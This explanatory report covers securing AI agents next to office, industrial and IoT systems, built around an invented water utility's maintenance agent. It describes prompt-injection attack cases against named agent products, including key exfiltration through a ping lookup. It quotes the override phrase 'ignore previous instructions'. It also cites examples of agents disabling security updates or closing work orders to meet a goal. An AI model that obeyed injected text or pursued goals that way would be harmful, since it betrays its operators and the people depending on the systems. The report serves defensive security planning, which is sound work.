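# Securing AI agents alongside conventional IT, industrial and IoT systems

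## IT, industrial systems, smart devices and AI agents compared

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is any program or service that the agent can call, such as an email account, a database or a command line. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text. The tools turn some of that text into actions, such as sending a message, changing a record or placing an order. Companies and public bodies now run agents on the same networks as their other computers, so the people who defend those networks have to protect the agents and also protect everything else from them.

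The older systems fall into three categories. Information technology (IT) covers ordinary office systems such as laptops, servers, email and databases. Operational technology (OT) covers computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumps, turbines or production lines. The Internet of Things (IoT) covers networked everyday or field devices, such as cameras, sensors, locks and thermostats. Each category has its own security practices, and a practice that works well in one can do damage in another.

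The running example is an invented water utility. Its office network handles email, billing and payroll, and its document store holds manuals, contracts and site plans. Computers control the pumps and chemical dosing at its treatment plant, and 2,000 networked sensors and cameras monitor its reservoirs, pipes and gates. The utility has also installed a maintenance agent, which reads email and plant data and opens work orders, the tickets that send a mechanic to a machine. At first, the agent has no direct control over any pump.

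### What security protects

Most of what defenders of computer systems try to preserve falls under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can reach information and systems promptly and reliably.

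This division was already in use by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed three categories of violation that specialists recognised: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Its examples of denial of use include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. At the water utility, a thief who copies customers' bank details breaches confidentiality. Someone who alters the stored chlorine readings breaches integrity, even if they never look at the originals. If the control-room screens go blank for an hour, the utility has lost availability.

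CISA reserves the word "safety" for functional safety, which means protecting people and property from physical harm caused by equipment, a kind of harm that none of the above quite covers. Security failures can cause safety failures. For example, a false chlorine reading becomes a safety problem when a controller acts on it and doses the water wrongly.

### How the priorities differ

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest comparison of office and industrial systems. In IT, the confidentiality and integrity of data come first, and a short outage is usually tolerable. Administrators install patches (corrections to faulty software) promptly, often with automatic tools, and reboot machines when they need to. Components last three to five years, so organisations replace insecure equipment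 fairly soon.

OT acts on physical things, and its basic unit is the control loop. At the treatment plant, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small dedicated computer. The controller compares the reading with a target (the set point) and changes the speed of a dosing pump. The loop then repeats, with each cycle taking from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch many loops at once from a control room. A supervisory system there collects readings from distant sites at fixed intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example) and can send new set points back.

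In industrial systems, human safety comes first and protection of the process second. NIST regards any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Rebooting a controller can interrupt the process, so engineers schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the owner test updates before installation. The equipment often stays in place for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, so many plants run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Some of it has no encryption, error logging or password protection, and no spare memory to add them. A vendor may also withdraw support if the owner installs third-party software, including security products, without approval.

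Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense for a payroll system, but on a control-room console the same rule could keep an operator from closing a valve in an emergency. NIST wants owners to control access to OT strictly without getting in operators' way.

The 2023 guide provides little guidance on agents. NIST has since begun to revise it, and the *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI and IoT in industrial settings.

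IoT devices often lack the security functions that customers need. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) defines an IoT device as one with at least one sensor or actuator that interacts with the physical world and at least one network interface. Many products also come with a phone app and a remote server, which need securing too. Customers frequently expect the products to last for decades. Manufacturers may work under strict cost limits, and the devices may operate in extreme heat or damp.

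These problems grow with the number of devices. Repair depends on whether the manufacturer still issues updates and whether anybody installs them. At ten minutes each, updating the utility's 2,000 devices by hand would take one person about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, which helps explain why such updates are rare. An attacker may have little use for one hijacked camera, but can control many hijacked devices together as a botnet. Fagan and colleagues cite the Mirai botnet, which helped prompt a US executive order on cybersecurity.

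### What happens inside an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian agency wrote in 2026 with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an LLM-based agent into five parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. Suppose a supervisor at the water utility asks the maintenance agent whether pump 4 needs attention this week. A typical run might go like this:

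1. Ordinary software around the model assembles a text from the utility's standing instructions, the supervisor's request and a description of each available tool. It passes the whole text to the model.
2. The model outputs a plan: search the mail for pump 4, fetch the past week's bearing temperatures, look up earlier repairs. No programmer wrote that sequence in advance.
3. The model outputs a line naming the mail tool and a search term. The surrounding software recognises a tool call, runs the search and adds the results to the text. Among them is a contractor's email about a grinding noise.
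4. Further calls bring in the temperatures, from a database of plant readings, and a note from the agent's memory that a mechanic replaced the bearing in March.
5. The model processes the longer text and outputs a call to the work-order tool, with the machine, the fault and a priority. The work-order system creates the ticket, and a mechanic's week changes.
6. The agent saves a short note to memory and reports back to the supervisor.

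The model in an AI agent only produces text. Other programs do the searching, fetching and ordering, so defenders can check the model's output before those programs act on it.

By the fifth step, though, the contractor's email and the utility's own instructions are part of the same text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, identifies this mixing as a basic weakness of LLMs, which process trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream without separating them at the source. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads, such as the contractor's email. An ordinary patch does not remove the mixing because it is part of how these models work.

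Agents are also harder to predict than the software around them, even when nobody is attacking. A billing program should produce the same bill whenever it receives the same input. CISA notes that LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. Turning off the randomness has limited benefit, because an attacker can still reword the input until the model outputs a prohibited action. Agents' tasks are also loosely defined. An agent asked whether pump 4 needs attention must decide what counts as attention, which emails matter and how urgent a grinding noise is.

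### Four ideas from older systems

Computer scientists worked out long ago how to build reasonably secure systems from parts they do not fully trust. Four of their ideas come up often in work on agents.

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs, or in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". On a phone, for example, a map app gets access to the user's location but not to the contact list. The rule limits damage from both accidents and attacks, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate after a misuse. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task changes with each request, and so do the permissions it needs.

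Saltzer and Schroeder define complete mediation as the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A hotel follows this rule when each door lock tests the key card at every entry. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. For example, if a guest checks out at noon, the key card should no longer open the door at one o'clock.

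The reference monitor is the component that checks each requested action against the security policy before the action happens, much as a bank approves or declines a card payment before any money moves. It is only useful if nobody can bypass it or tamper with it, and if it is small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. On a phone, it includes the operating system and the hardware that verifies it at start-up. A bug in the operating system can expose the data of every app on the phone rather than just one, so engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small.

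*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats the trusted base of current agents as resting on the LLM itself, which makes that base probabilistic, and warns that building provable defences on it may be impossible. Suppose a model acting as the monitor refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. If an attacker can keep sending emails, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that.

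*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes avoiding this difficulty by leaving the model out of the trusted base. Designers would treat the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, as untrusted and subject to rules enforced from outside. If only a sentence in its instructions stops the utility's agent from ordering a plant shutdown, the model is part of the trusted base, even if the utility's diagrams show otherwise. If the work-order system rejects shutdown orders from the agent's account, the utility no longer depends on the model for that rule. This arrangement is better, but the paper acknowledges that the monitor enforces the policy as written, which may not match what the organisation wanted. The monitor would still allow a needless order for the wrong pump.

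### Overlapping categories

The four kinds of system overlap. OT has been adopting standard office computers, operating systems and network protocols for years, and has lost much of its isolation as a result. The definition of OT that CISA uses includes physical access control, so a networked lock on the utility's gate is both OT and IoT. An AI agent is itself an IT system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners stress that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, that they face many of the same threats as other IT, and that organisations should secure them within their existing programmes.

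But an agent can also reach systems in the other families through its tools. CISA says language models typically sit on the business side of an industrial site, often with data exported from the plant, and the maintenance agent fits that description. If it is given a tool that changes set points, it becomes part of the control system and its actions can affect safety. The Australian-led guidance would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. Opening work orders is arguably low-risk, but it is much more doubtful that a water utility's email and plant data count as non-sensitive.

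The table describes a typical system of each kind, but a system can fit more than one column. For example, the OT column also applies to an AI agent that controls a pump.

| | Office IT | OT | IoT devices | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders protect | Data, above all its confidentiality and integrity | Human safety, then the physical process | The device's readings and functions, and the network behind it | The data and systems that the agent's tools can reach |
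| Who or what gives instructions | Staff and administrators, through fixed programs | Operators and engineers, through control programs that respond to sensors | The owner, through an app or server, and the maker's built-in software | Users and administrators, plus any text the agent reads if prompt injection succeeds |
| How predictable the behaviour is | High, apart from faults | High by design, often with strict timing | Usually high, within a narrow function | Lower: the same request can lead to different actions |
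| How people repair it | Frequent patches, often automatic; reboots | Tested updates during planned outages | Maker's updates where they exist; otherwise replacement | Ordinary patches for the software; new instructions, permissions or models for the behaviour, with no complete fix for prompt injection |
| Worst outcome | Mass data theft or a halted business | Death, environmental damage or destroyed equipment | Spying, a botnet, or physical harm if the device controls something | Misuse of all the agent's access, including physical harm if it controls OT or IoT |

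## Listing AI agents and fitting them into existing security frameworks

An organisation cannot limit the access of AI agents it does not know about, so the first step is to list them. Most organisations already keep inventories of their computers, software and suppliers, but an agent does not fit neatly into any of these because it is software that also holds an account, as an employee does, and often depends on a model that another company runs.

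*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft by NIST staff and colleagues (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), recommends that inventories of AI used for cyber defence include models, agents, data, keys and APIs (the connections through which one program calls another), along with their integrations and permissions. That list is sensible for any agent, but operators of a site with pumps also need to know what physical effects the agent can cause and whether anyone can undo them.

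The record for the water utility's maintenance agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of maintenance, who answers for what the agent does; the IT department runs it |
| Purpose | Find machines that need attention and open work orders |
| Model | A commercial LLM on the supplier's servers; the supplier can change the version |
| Tools | Mail search, plant-readings database, repair history, work-order system, memory |
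| Data it reads | The maintenance department's email, exported plant readings, past repairs, its own notes |
| Data it writes | Work orders and notes |
| Credentials | One account, left over from an old reporting program, which can read every mailbox in the department and can open, edit and close work orders |
| Who can supply text to it | Staff, contractors and anyone who emails the department |
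| Physical effects | None directly; a work order sends a mechanic, who may stop a pump |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel an order until the mechanic starts; nobody can recall leaked email |
| How to stop it | IT disables the account, and maintenance staff go back to reading the mail themselves |

The credentials row shows that the agent's account can close work orders as well as open them, although its job is only to open them. Closing a genuine order would leave the pump unchecked, which is more serious than wasting a mechanic's afternoon on a needless one. Filling in the form lets the utility find this problem before anything goes wrong.

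The inventory includes a row on who can supply text because anyone who can email the department can try to instruct the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. This row would be unusual in an ordinary software inventory.

### Agents that nobody listed

Employees adopt some AI agents without going through the IT department. For example, an engineer at the utility might sign up for an online assistant and give it access to her work mailbox to summarise contractors' emails. This involves no new server or purchase order, so finding the assistant means looking for a permission in the mail system, traffic to an AI company and perhaps a charge on an expense card.

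Vendors may also add AI to software the utility already uses. If the supplier of the work-order software builds an assistant into its next update, the utility's inventory will still list the software but no longer describe what it does. Megas and colleagues warn that embedded AI makes inventories harder to keep current and can be difficult to spot in products bought from others. They also advise checking the terms of service for who owns the data and what the supplier may do with it. The utility could ask its suppliers to announce new AI features before switching them on, and include that requirement in the next contract.

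Network records help somewhat. The same draft suggests sorting traffic into four groups by source: people inside the organisation, ordinary automated processes, internal AI tools, and anything outside the organisation. But an assistant built into the work-order software may contact the same vendor servers the software has always contacted, so the traffic could look much as it did before.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents, which the organisation periodically compares with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the registry. The registry then serves as a control, because an unregistered agent stops working and its owner has to come forward. It would not catch the engineer's assistant if the assistant uses her login, because the mail system could not distinguish the assistant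 from her. Some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task, so the registry should record whether that is allowed.

Registration should be quick, because a month-long process gives staff a good reason to avoid it. The record also needs an update whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change.

### Ranking the risk

The Australian-led guidance comes from cyber agencies in every country of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It sorts agent risks into five categories, which work well as a checklist for each record.

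**Privilege risks** come from excessive access or stolen identities. In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account took every action. The agent is a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it.

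**Design and configuration risks** come from how people set up the agent. Examples include adding an outside component without vetting it, or checking permissions only at start-up, which breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation.

**Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. Similarly, the utility's agent could close work orders before the work is done if its instructions stress keeping the backlog short.

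**Structural risks** come from connections among agents, tools and outside services. Errors spread when one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. The utility has only one agent, so this risk is small for now. It would grow if the work-order vendor's new assistant began acting on the orders that the maintenance agent writes.

**Accountability risks** make it difficult to find out what caused an action. Records may be scattered across several systems, or so long and repetitive that the useful part is hard to find. Running the same request again may not reproduce the action.

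These categories overlap, and one incident can involve several of them. They also do not say which agent deserves attention first. For that, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It is important to rate each action separately, because the maintenance agent's actions differ a great deal:

- Opening a needless work order is fairly likely, but it is cheap and easy to cancel. The risk is low.
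- Copying a confidential email into a work order that contractors can read is less likely, but nobody can undo it once a contractor has looked. The risk is medium.
- Closing a genuine order for a chemical dosing pump may be unlikely, but staff might not notice until the pump fails. The risk is high.

The agent as a whole should be ranked high, the same as its riskiest action, because an average would hide the one action that could affect the water. The guidance prescribes no formula, and multiplying guessed scores would mostly add false precision. If IT removes the account's permission to edit and close orders, the agent's rank drops to medium. Until then, using the agent is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

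### One security programme or two

The utility must also decide who maintains this list. It could give the job to the people who already protect its laptops and servers, or treat AI security as a separate discipline with its own staff, rules and tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour the existing programme because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". They also point out that information moves constantly between the AI and non-AI parts of an organisation, which makes AI risks hard to isolate. At the utility, an attack by email would pass through the ordinary mail filter, misuse an ordinary account and leave traces in the ordinary logs. A separate AI team would need access to all of these and would often need the IT department's help.

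Katerina Megas, Barbara Cuthill and their co-authors also present their profile as an addition to existing frameworks. Much of it consists of the sentence "Standard cybersecurity practices apply," which is the advice for securing AI systems in six of seven consecutive entries on managing suppliers. They explain that AI systems depend more heavily on suppliers than most software does, which makes managing suppliers more important, but that the methods stay the same.

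There are good arguments on the other side, some from the same documents. The Australian-led guidance acknowledges that security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and governance designed for people does not always work for agents. For example, many organisations close a staff account when the personnel department reports that its holder has left. The department has no departure to report for an agent, so the agent's account stays open. Megas and colleagues add that weaknesses in AI systems are harder to find and diagnose than those in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model.

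The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also had to define a new kind of incident. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls, although neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to. Conventional security is mostly organised around an adversary, which these incidents lack. The document builds on existing NIST guidance but says that agents introduce "novel considerations", mainly because they act on their own and because the most advanced ones are skilled at hacking. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such systems, though it may also apply to those that use them.

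*CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reported that security leaders were struggling to modernise their routine practices and keep over-privileged agents from causing harm.

On the technical side, this dispute is about the model itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes a probabilistic trusted base, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that old methods are enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes enforcing rules from outside the model, which is in effect the conventional answer.

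None of these documents proposes abandoning conventional security, so they disagree less than they seem to. The case for a single programme is stronger, because that programme already covers almost everything a compromised agent can damage. But "standard practices apply" only helps an organisation that follows them. If the utility has never reviewed its old accounts, that advice will not fix the one its agent inherited. Someone on the existing team also needs to know how prompt injection works and have time to test for it. There is little evidence for either arrangement. The Australian-led guidance illustrates its risks with invented scenarios and does not compare organisations that chose different arrangements.

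### The main frameworks in late 2026

The American frameworks appear under two sets of names. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on 29 September, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST has accordingly changed "AI" to "SI" in its project titles, but its earlier publications keep their old wording.

**The Cyber AI Profile**, now the Cyber SI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the profile proposes a priority from 1 (the highest) to 3 and gives advice in three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, such as the utility's maintenance agent. "Defend" covers using AI for protection, for instance to sort through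 security alerts. "Thwart", which even an organisation without AI would need, covers preparing for attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing emails to the utility's staff.

The profile is still a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. It held a workshop in January and three online sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the page for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes that participants raised in January, including the need for consistent terms and how to keep the profile stable over time. A utility can use the draft as a checklist today, but the details are likely to change.

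NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains individual safeguards such as account management and event logging. A control overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explains how to adapt them. NIST has proposed separate overlay use cases for single agents and for groups of agents. DHInsights, a digital health publication, gives workplace copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents, and describes the groups as agents that coordinate to complete complex workflows.

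The agent overlay will arrive last, as the fifth of five volumes set out in an annotated outline from NIST (2026). NIST meant to issue drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow. But the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline when NIST updated the page on 20 October. That outline covers predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from data. One of its two use cases, a system that analyses sensor readings, predicts failures and automates maintenance work orders, is close to the water utility's. The utility could borrow from it for the plant-data half of its agent's work, but the outline gives much less guidance on an agent that reads strangers' emails and chooses its own tools.

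NIST has moved faster on naming the attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sets out a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the harm. NIST published the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. The taxonomy may help with the overlays, because NIST builds those by matching the attacks in it to controls in its catalogue.

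**OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*** lists major security risks in applications built on agents. OWASP is a non-profit best known for a similar list about web applications. The agentic list is easily confused with OWASP's separate 2025 list for LLM applications, but it is the better place to start for an agent that can open work orders.

**MITRE ATLAS** is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems and the countermeasures to them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, also maintains ATT&CK, the equivalent catalogue for conventional attacks. The frameworks refer to one another. For example, the profile's entry on managing identities points to two ATLAS countermeasures. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, but cautions that ATLAS and the 2025 OWASP list concentrate on weaknesses in language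 models and may miss attacks that only work on agents.

**ETSI EN 304 223** is a European standard that sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has already published it, so the utility can write it into a supplier's contract more easily than guidance that NIST is still revising. The standard covers AI systems generally, so the utility would still need its own terms for what the agent may do.

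### One control, two frameworks

Account management, control AC-02 in SP 800-53, shows how much these frameworks add in practice. It covers how an organisation opens, reviews and closes accounts. The utility presumably does this for its staff, but it would still have to work out what changes when the account belongs to an agent.

The Cyber AI Profile has six entries on identity and access, and two of them cite AC-02. One advises giving each AI system its own traceable identity and credentials. The maintenance agent doesn't have its own identity, because it uses an account that belonged to an old reporting program. If someone finds a wrongly closed work order, the log will show the old program's name, and investigators will start by looking at the wrong system. The other entry calls for separate permission policies for AI systems that limit each agent to what its role requires. Under "Defend",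 the profile also recommends reviewing agents' privileges periodically, as organisations do for other powerful accounts.

For securing AI systems, the other four entries on identity and access refer only to standard practice. Of the six entries, only the two that cite AC-02 have priority 1.

The overlay outline, by contrast, omits AC-02 because it assumes that the organisation already has NIST's moderate set of controls in place. Its nearest example is AC-06, least privilege, under which the organisation should authorise the minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines". A pipeline here is an automated chain of steps that prepares data or updates a model. The outline keeps the existing rule and extends the list of things it applies to.

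NIST adds explanation to all eleven of the outline's example controls and adjusts a setting in one, but leaves the basic requirements unchanged. So far this supports the agencies that want to extend existing frameworks, though the examples are for predictive AI, and agents may need bigger changes.

Both documents leave some decisions to the utility. The profile calls for periodic reviews without specifying an interval, and it gives little guidance on permissions that should change with each task. NIST is working on agent identity separately, in a series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Meanwhile, the utility could tie its account reviews to the inventory, so that a new tool, model version or owner would trigger a review. An agent whose owner leaves would lose its account unless someone else agreed to take responsibility for the agent.

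## Working out how an agent can be attacked or go wrong

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they could get in and what they could damage. A team usually draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data that passes between them, then marks the trust boundaries, where data from a less trusted place enters a more trusted one. The team then asks what an attacker could send, read or change at each boundary.

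This exercise reveals plenty of problems with the water utility's maintenance agent, such as someone stealing the account's password or breaking into the work-order server through an unpatched fault. The usual defences apply to both. But the method relies on each box in the drawing doing a fixed job, and the box labelled "model" can request anything the agent's tools can do, depending on the text it has just received. An arrow from "email" to "model" therefore in effect connects everyone who can email the department to every tool the agent has.

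### Why conventional threat models need additions

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* identifies four difficulties in applying conventional security to agents. One is the probabilistic trusted base, which arises when security depends on the model itself. Training a model not to leak data doesn't guarantee that it won't. Many processors, by contrast, have a no-execute bit, a setting that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs anything stored there. An LLM also converts text into numbers that vary continuously, so attackers can use optimisation software to search for harmless-looking inputs that produce the wrong result.

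The paper suggests checking the model's decisions against outside facts. For example, a research system called SkillFence uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings.

Another difficulty is that the right permissions depend on the task. The paper's example is a browser agent asked to comment on an issue in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue's page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Wiping the agent's working text and setting new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps that text, it may contain an attacker's words when the system works out the new permissions.

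The line between an agent's decision and its action can also be unclear, which makes it hard to know where to put a check. An Android app has to request the user's location from the operating system, so the operating system can check the permission at that point. There is no such point when an agent works by moving a mouse pointer. A click in one corner of the screen might display a work order today and close it after the vendor rearranges the page. A rule about clicks would soon break, and a rule like "never disrupt maintenance" is too vague for a program to check.

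ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because they show what the agent is changing regardless of how it clicked. In another system, CaMeL, the agent first writes its plan as a program, which ordinary software can analyse before anything runs. CaMeL needs tools with clear meanings, such as "close order 311".

Finally, agents sometimes need to follow instructions from outside. If a contractor emails the utility to say that pump 5 has the same faulty bearing as pump 4 and should be checked too, a good maintenance agent would act on that. The next email, which looks much like the first, says that the repair to a dosing pump is finished and the order can be closed. That might be true, or the email might come from an attacker. The paper distinguishes useful changes of task from harmful ones by where the instruction came from and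 how far it changes the task.

Web browsers have a similar problem, because pages routinely load programs from other sites. But a browser tracks which address each program came from and restricts what it can do. Agents usually have no reliable record of where each piece of text came from and, at best, a probabilistic way to restrict what that text can do.

### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

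Security staff new to prompt injection often compare it to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. Suppose customers of the water utility look up their bills by surname, and the web page builds its command by pasting whatever they type between two quotation marks. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's bills.

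Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, stop this. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The text can only fill the gap, so the database looks for a customer whose surname is that whole text and finds nobody.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because LLMs do not separate instructions from data. A database treats commands and data differently, but an LLM only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can tag an email as data or train the model to give priority to the real instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the model still processes the email and the instructions in the same way. Blocking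 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even less effective because an attacker can rephrase the request in endless ways.

David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts they can ever fully fix this one. Threat modelling should therefore assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. At the utility, a stranger with an email address could then read every mailbox in the department and close every open work order. If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, David C suggests that the task may not suit an LLM.

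He also relays a proposal, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A contractor may report a fault to the utility but may not close an order, so an agent that has just read a contractor's email could open an order but not close one. This would restrict the agent in almost every run, because it nearly always reads outsiders' email.

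*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the same comparison more hopefully, treating prepared statements as a precedent and making a provable separation of instructions from data a research goal. But it conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past any separation that depends on the model. For now, the two sources give the utility much the same advice, to expect some injections to succeed and to limit what they can do.

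### Eleven attacks on real products

Both research papers on agent security analyse the same eleven attacks and list the security principles each one violated. They include least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance, which means that attackers cannot alter the parts that enforce the rules. Two others are that sensitive data should not reach people or places that should not have it ("information flow"), and that the design should allow for people who approve or configure things wrongly ("human weak link").

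| Product or target | How the attack worked | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden prompt in a message made it put private data into a link, which sent the data out when the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made it publish its whole file system online | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory | A document or website planted instructions that sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
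| Amp | An injected prompt made it edit its own settings, so the attacker's code ran on the developer's machine | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded text file contained disguised code that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| LLM command-line tools | Injected text made them output control codes that the terminal executed | Complete mediation, information flow |
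| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page led it to copy personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, leaked secrets | A planted prompt made it send stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | A malicious support ticket made it leak secrets from the developer's files | Least privilege, information flow |
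| Claude Code | Hidden text in a code file made it leak keys through a network command | Least privilege, information flow |
| Computer-use agents | A web page led them to copy a command and paste it into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

All eleven attacks violated information flow, six violated least privilege, and three violated complete mediation. Two violated tamper resistance, and two involved the human weak link. The information flow count is less informative than it looks, because the papers define information flow to include both secrets leaving the system and untrusted instructions entering it, which covers nearly any prompt injection.

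The classification also involves judgement. In the ChatGPT case, the table in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves least privilege blank, although the text lists it as violated. The researchers chose the cases as representative examples, so the totals do not show how common each failure is. No case involves industrial equipment.

The attack on Claude Code, a programming agent, shows how a sensible defence can fail. Its designers required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but they allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, to run without approval. To reach a named computer, `ping` first looks up the name on the network. The injected text told the agent to read secret keys and put them into the name, so the lookup delivered the keys to the attacker. A threat model would probably have listed `ping` as a harmless diagnostic tool.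 A more useful one would cover what an attacker could do with each tool by choosing its inputs.

The attack on Cursor, a code editor, worked only if the developer had turned off approvals, either for the ticket system or altogether. Simple rewording got past the model's safety training.

### How often injections succeed

If each malicious email independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the maintenance agent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent.

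Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test of the Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6 per cent in ten attempts and 63 per cent in 100. With independent attempts, it would have been about 38 per cent in ten and 99 per cent in 100.

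A likely reason is that attempts against the same target tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, one target in a hundred might be completely vulnerable and the other 99 completely safe. The average success rate would still be 1 per cent, but 500 attempts against a safe target would all fail. An attacker who found the vulnerable one would succeed every time.

The independence assumption also ignores the fact that attackers learn. In January 2025, NIST reported that new attacks raised the success rate against an agent from 11 to 81 per cent. The model tested is now long out of date, but the test showed how much a result can depend on the attacker's effort. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, adaptive attackers, who design an attack around a particular defence, have beaten published defences that mark where data begins and ends and others that scan data for hidden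 instructions. A defence's original test results may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform once attackers have studied it.

An attacker can do some of that studying in private, because the utility's agent uses a commercial model that anyone can rent and practise on. The attacker would still have to guess the utility's instructions and tools, so some failed attempts would probably reach the real agent. For this reason, David C recommends watching for failed tool calls.

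How often attacks succeed also depends on how the agent works. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes how the company tested the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

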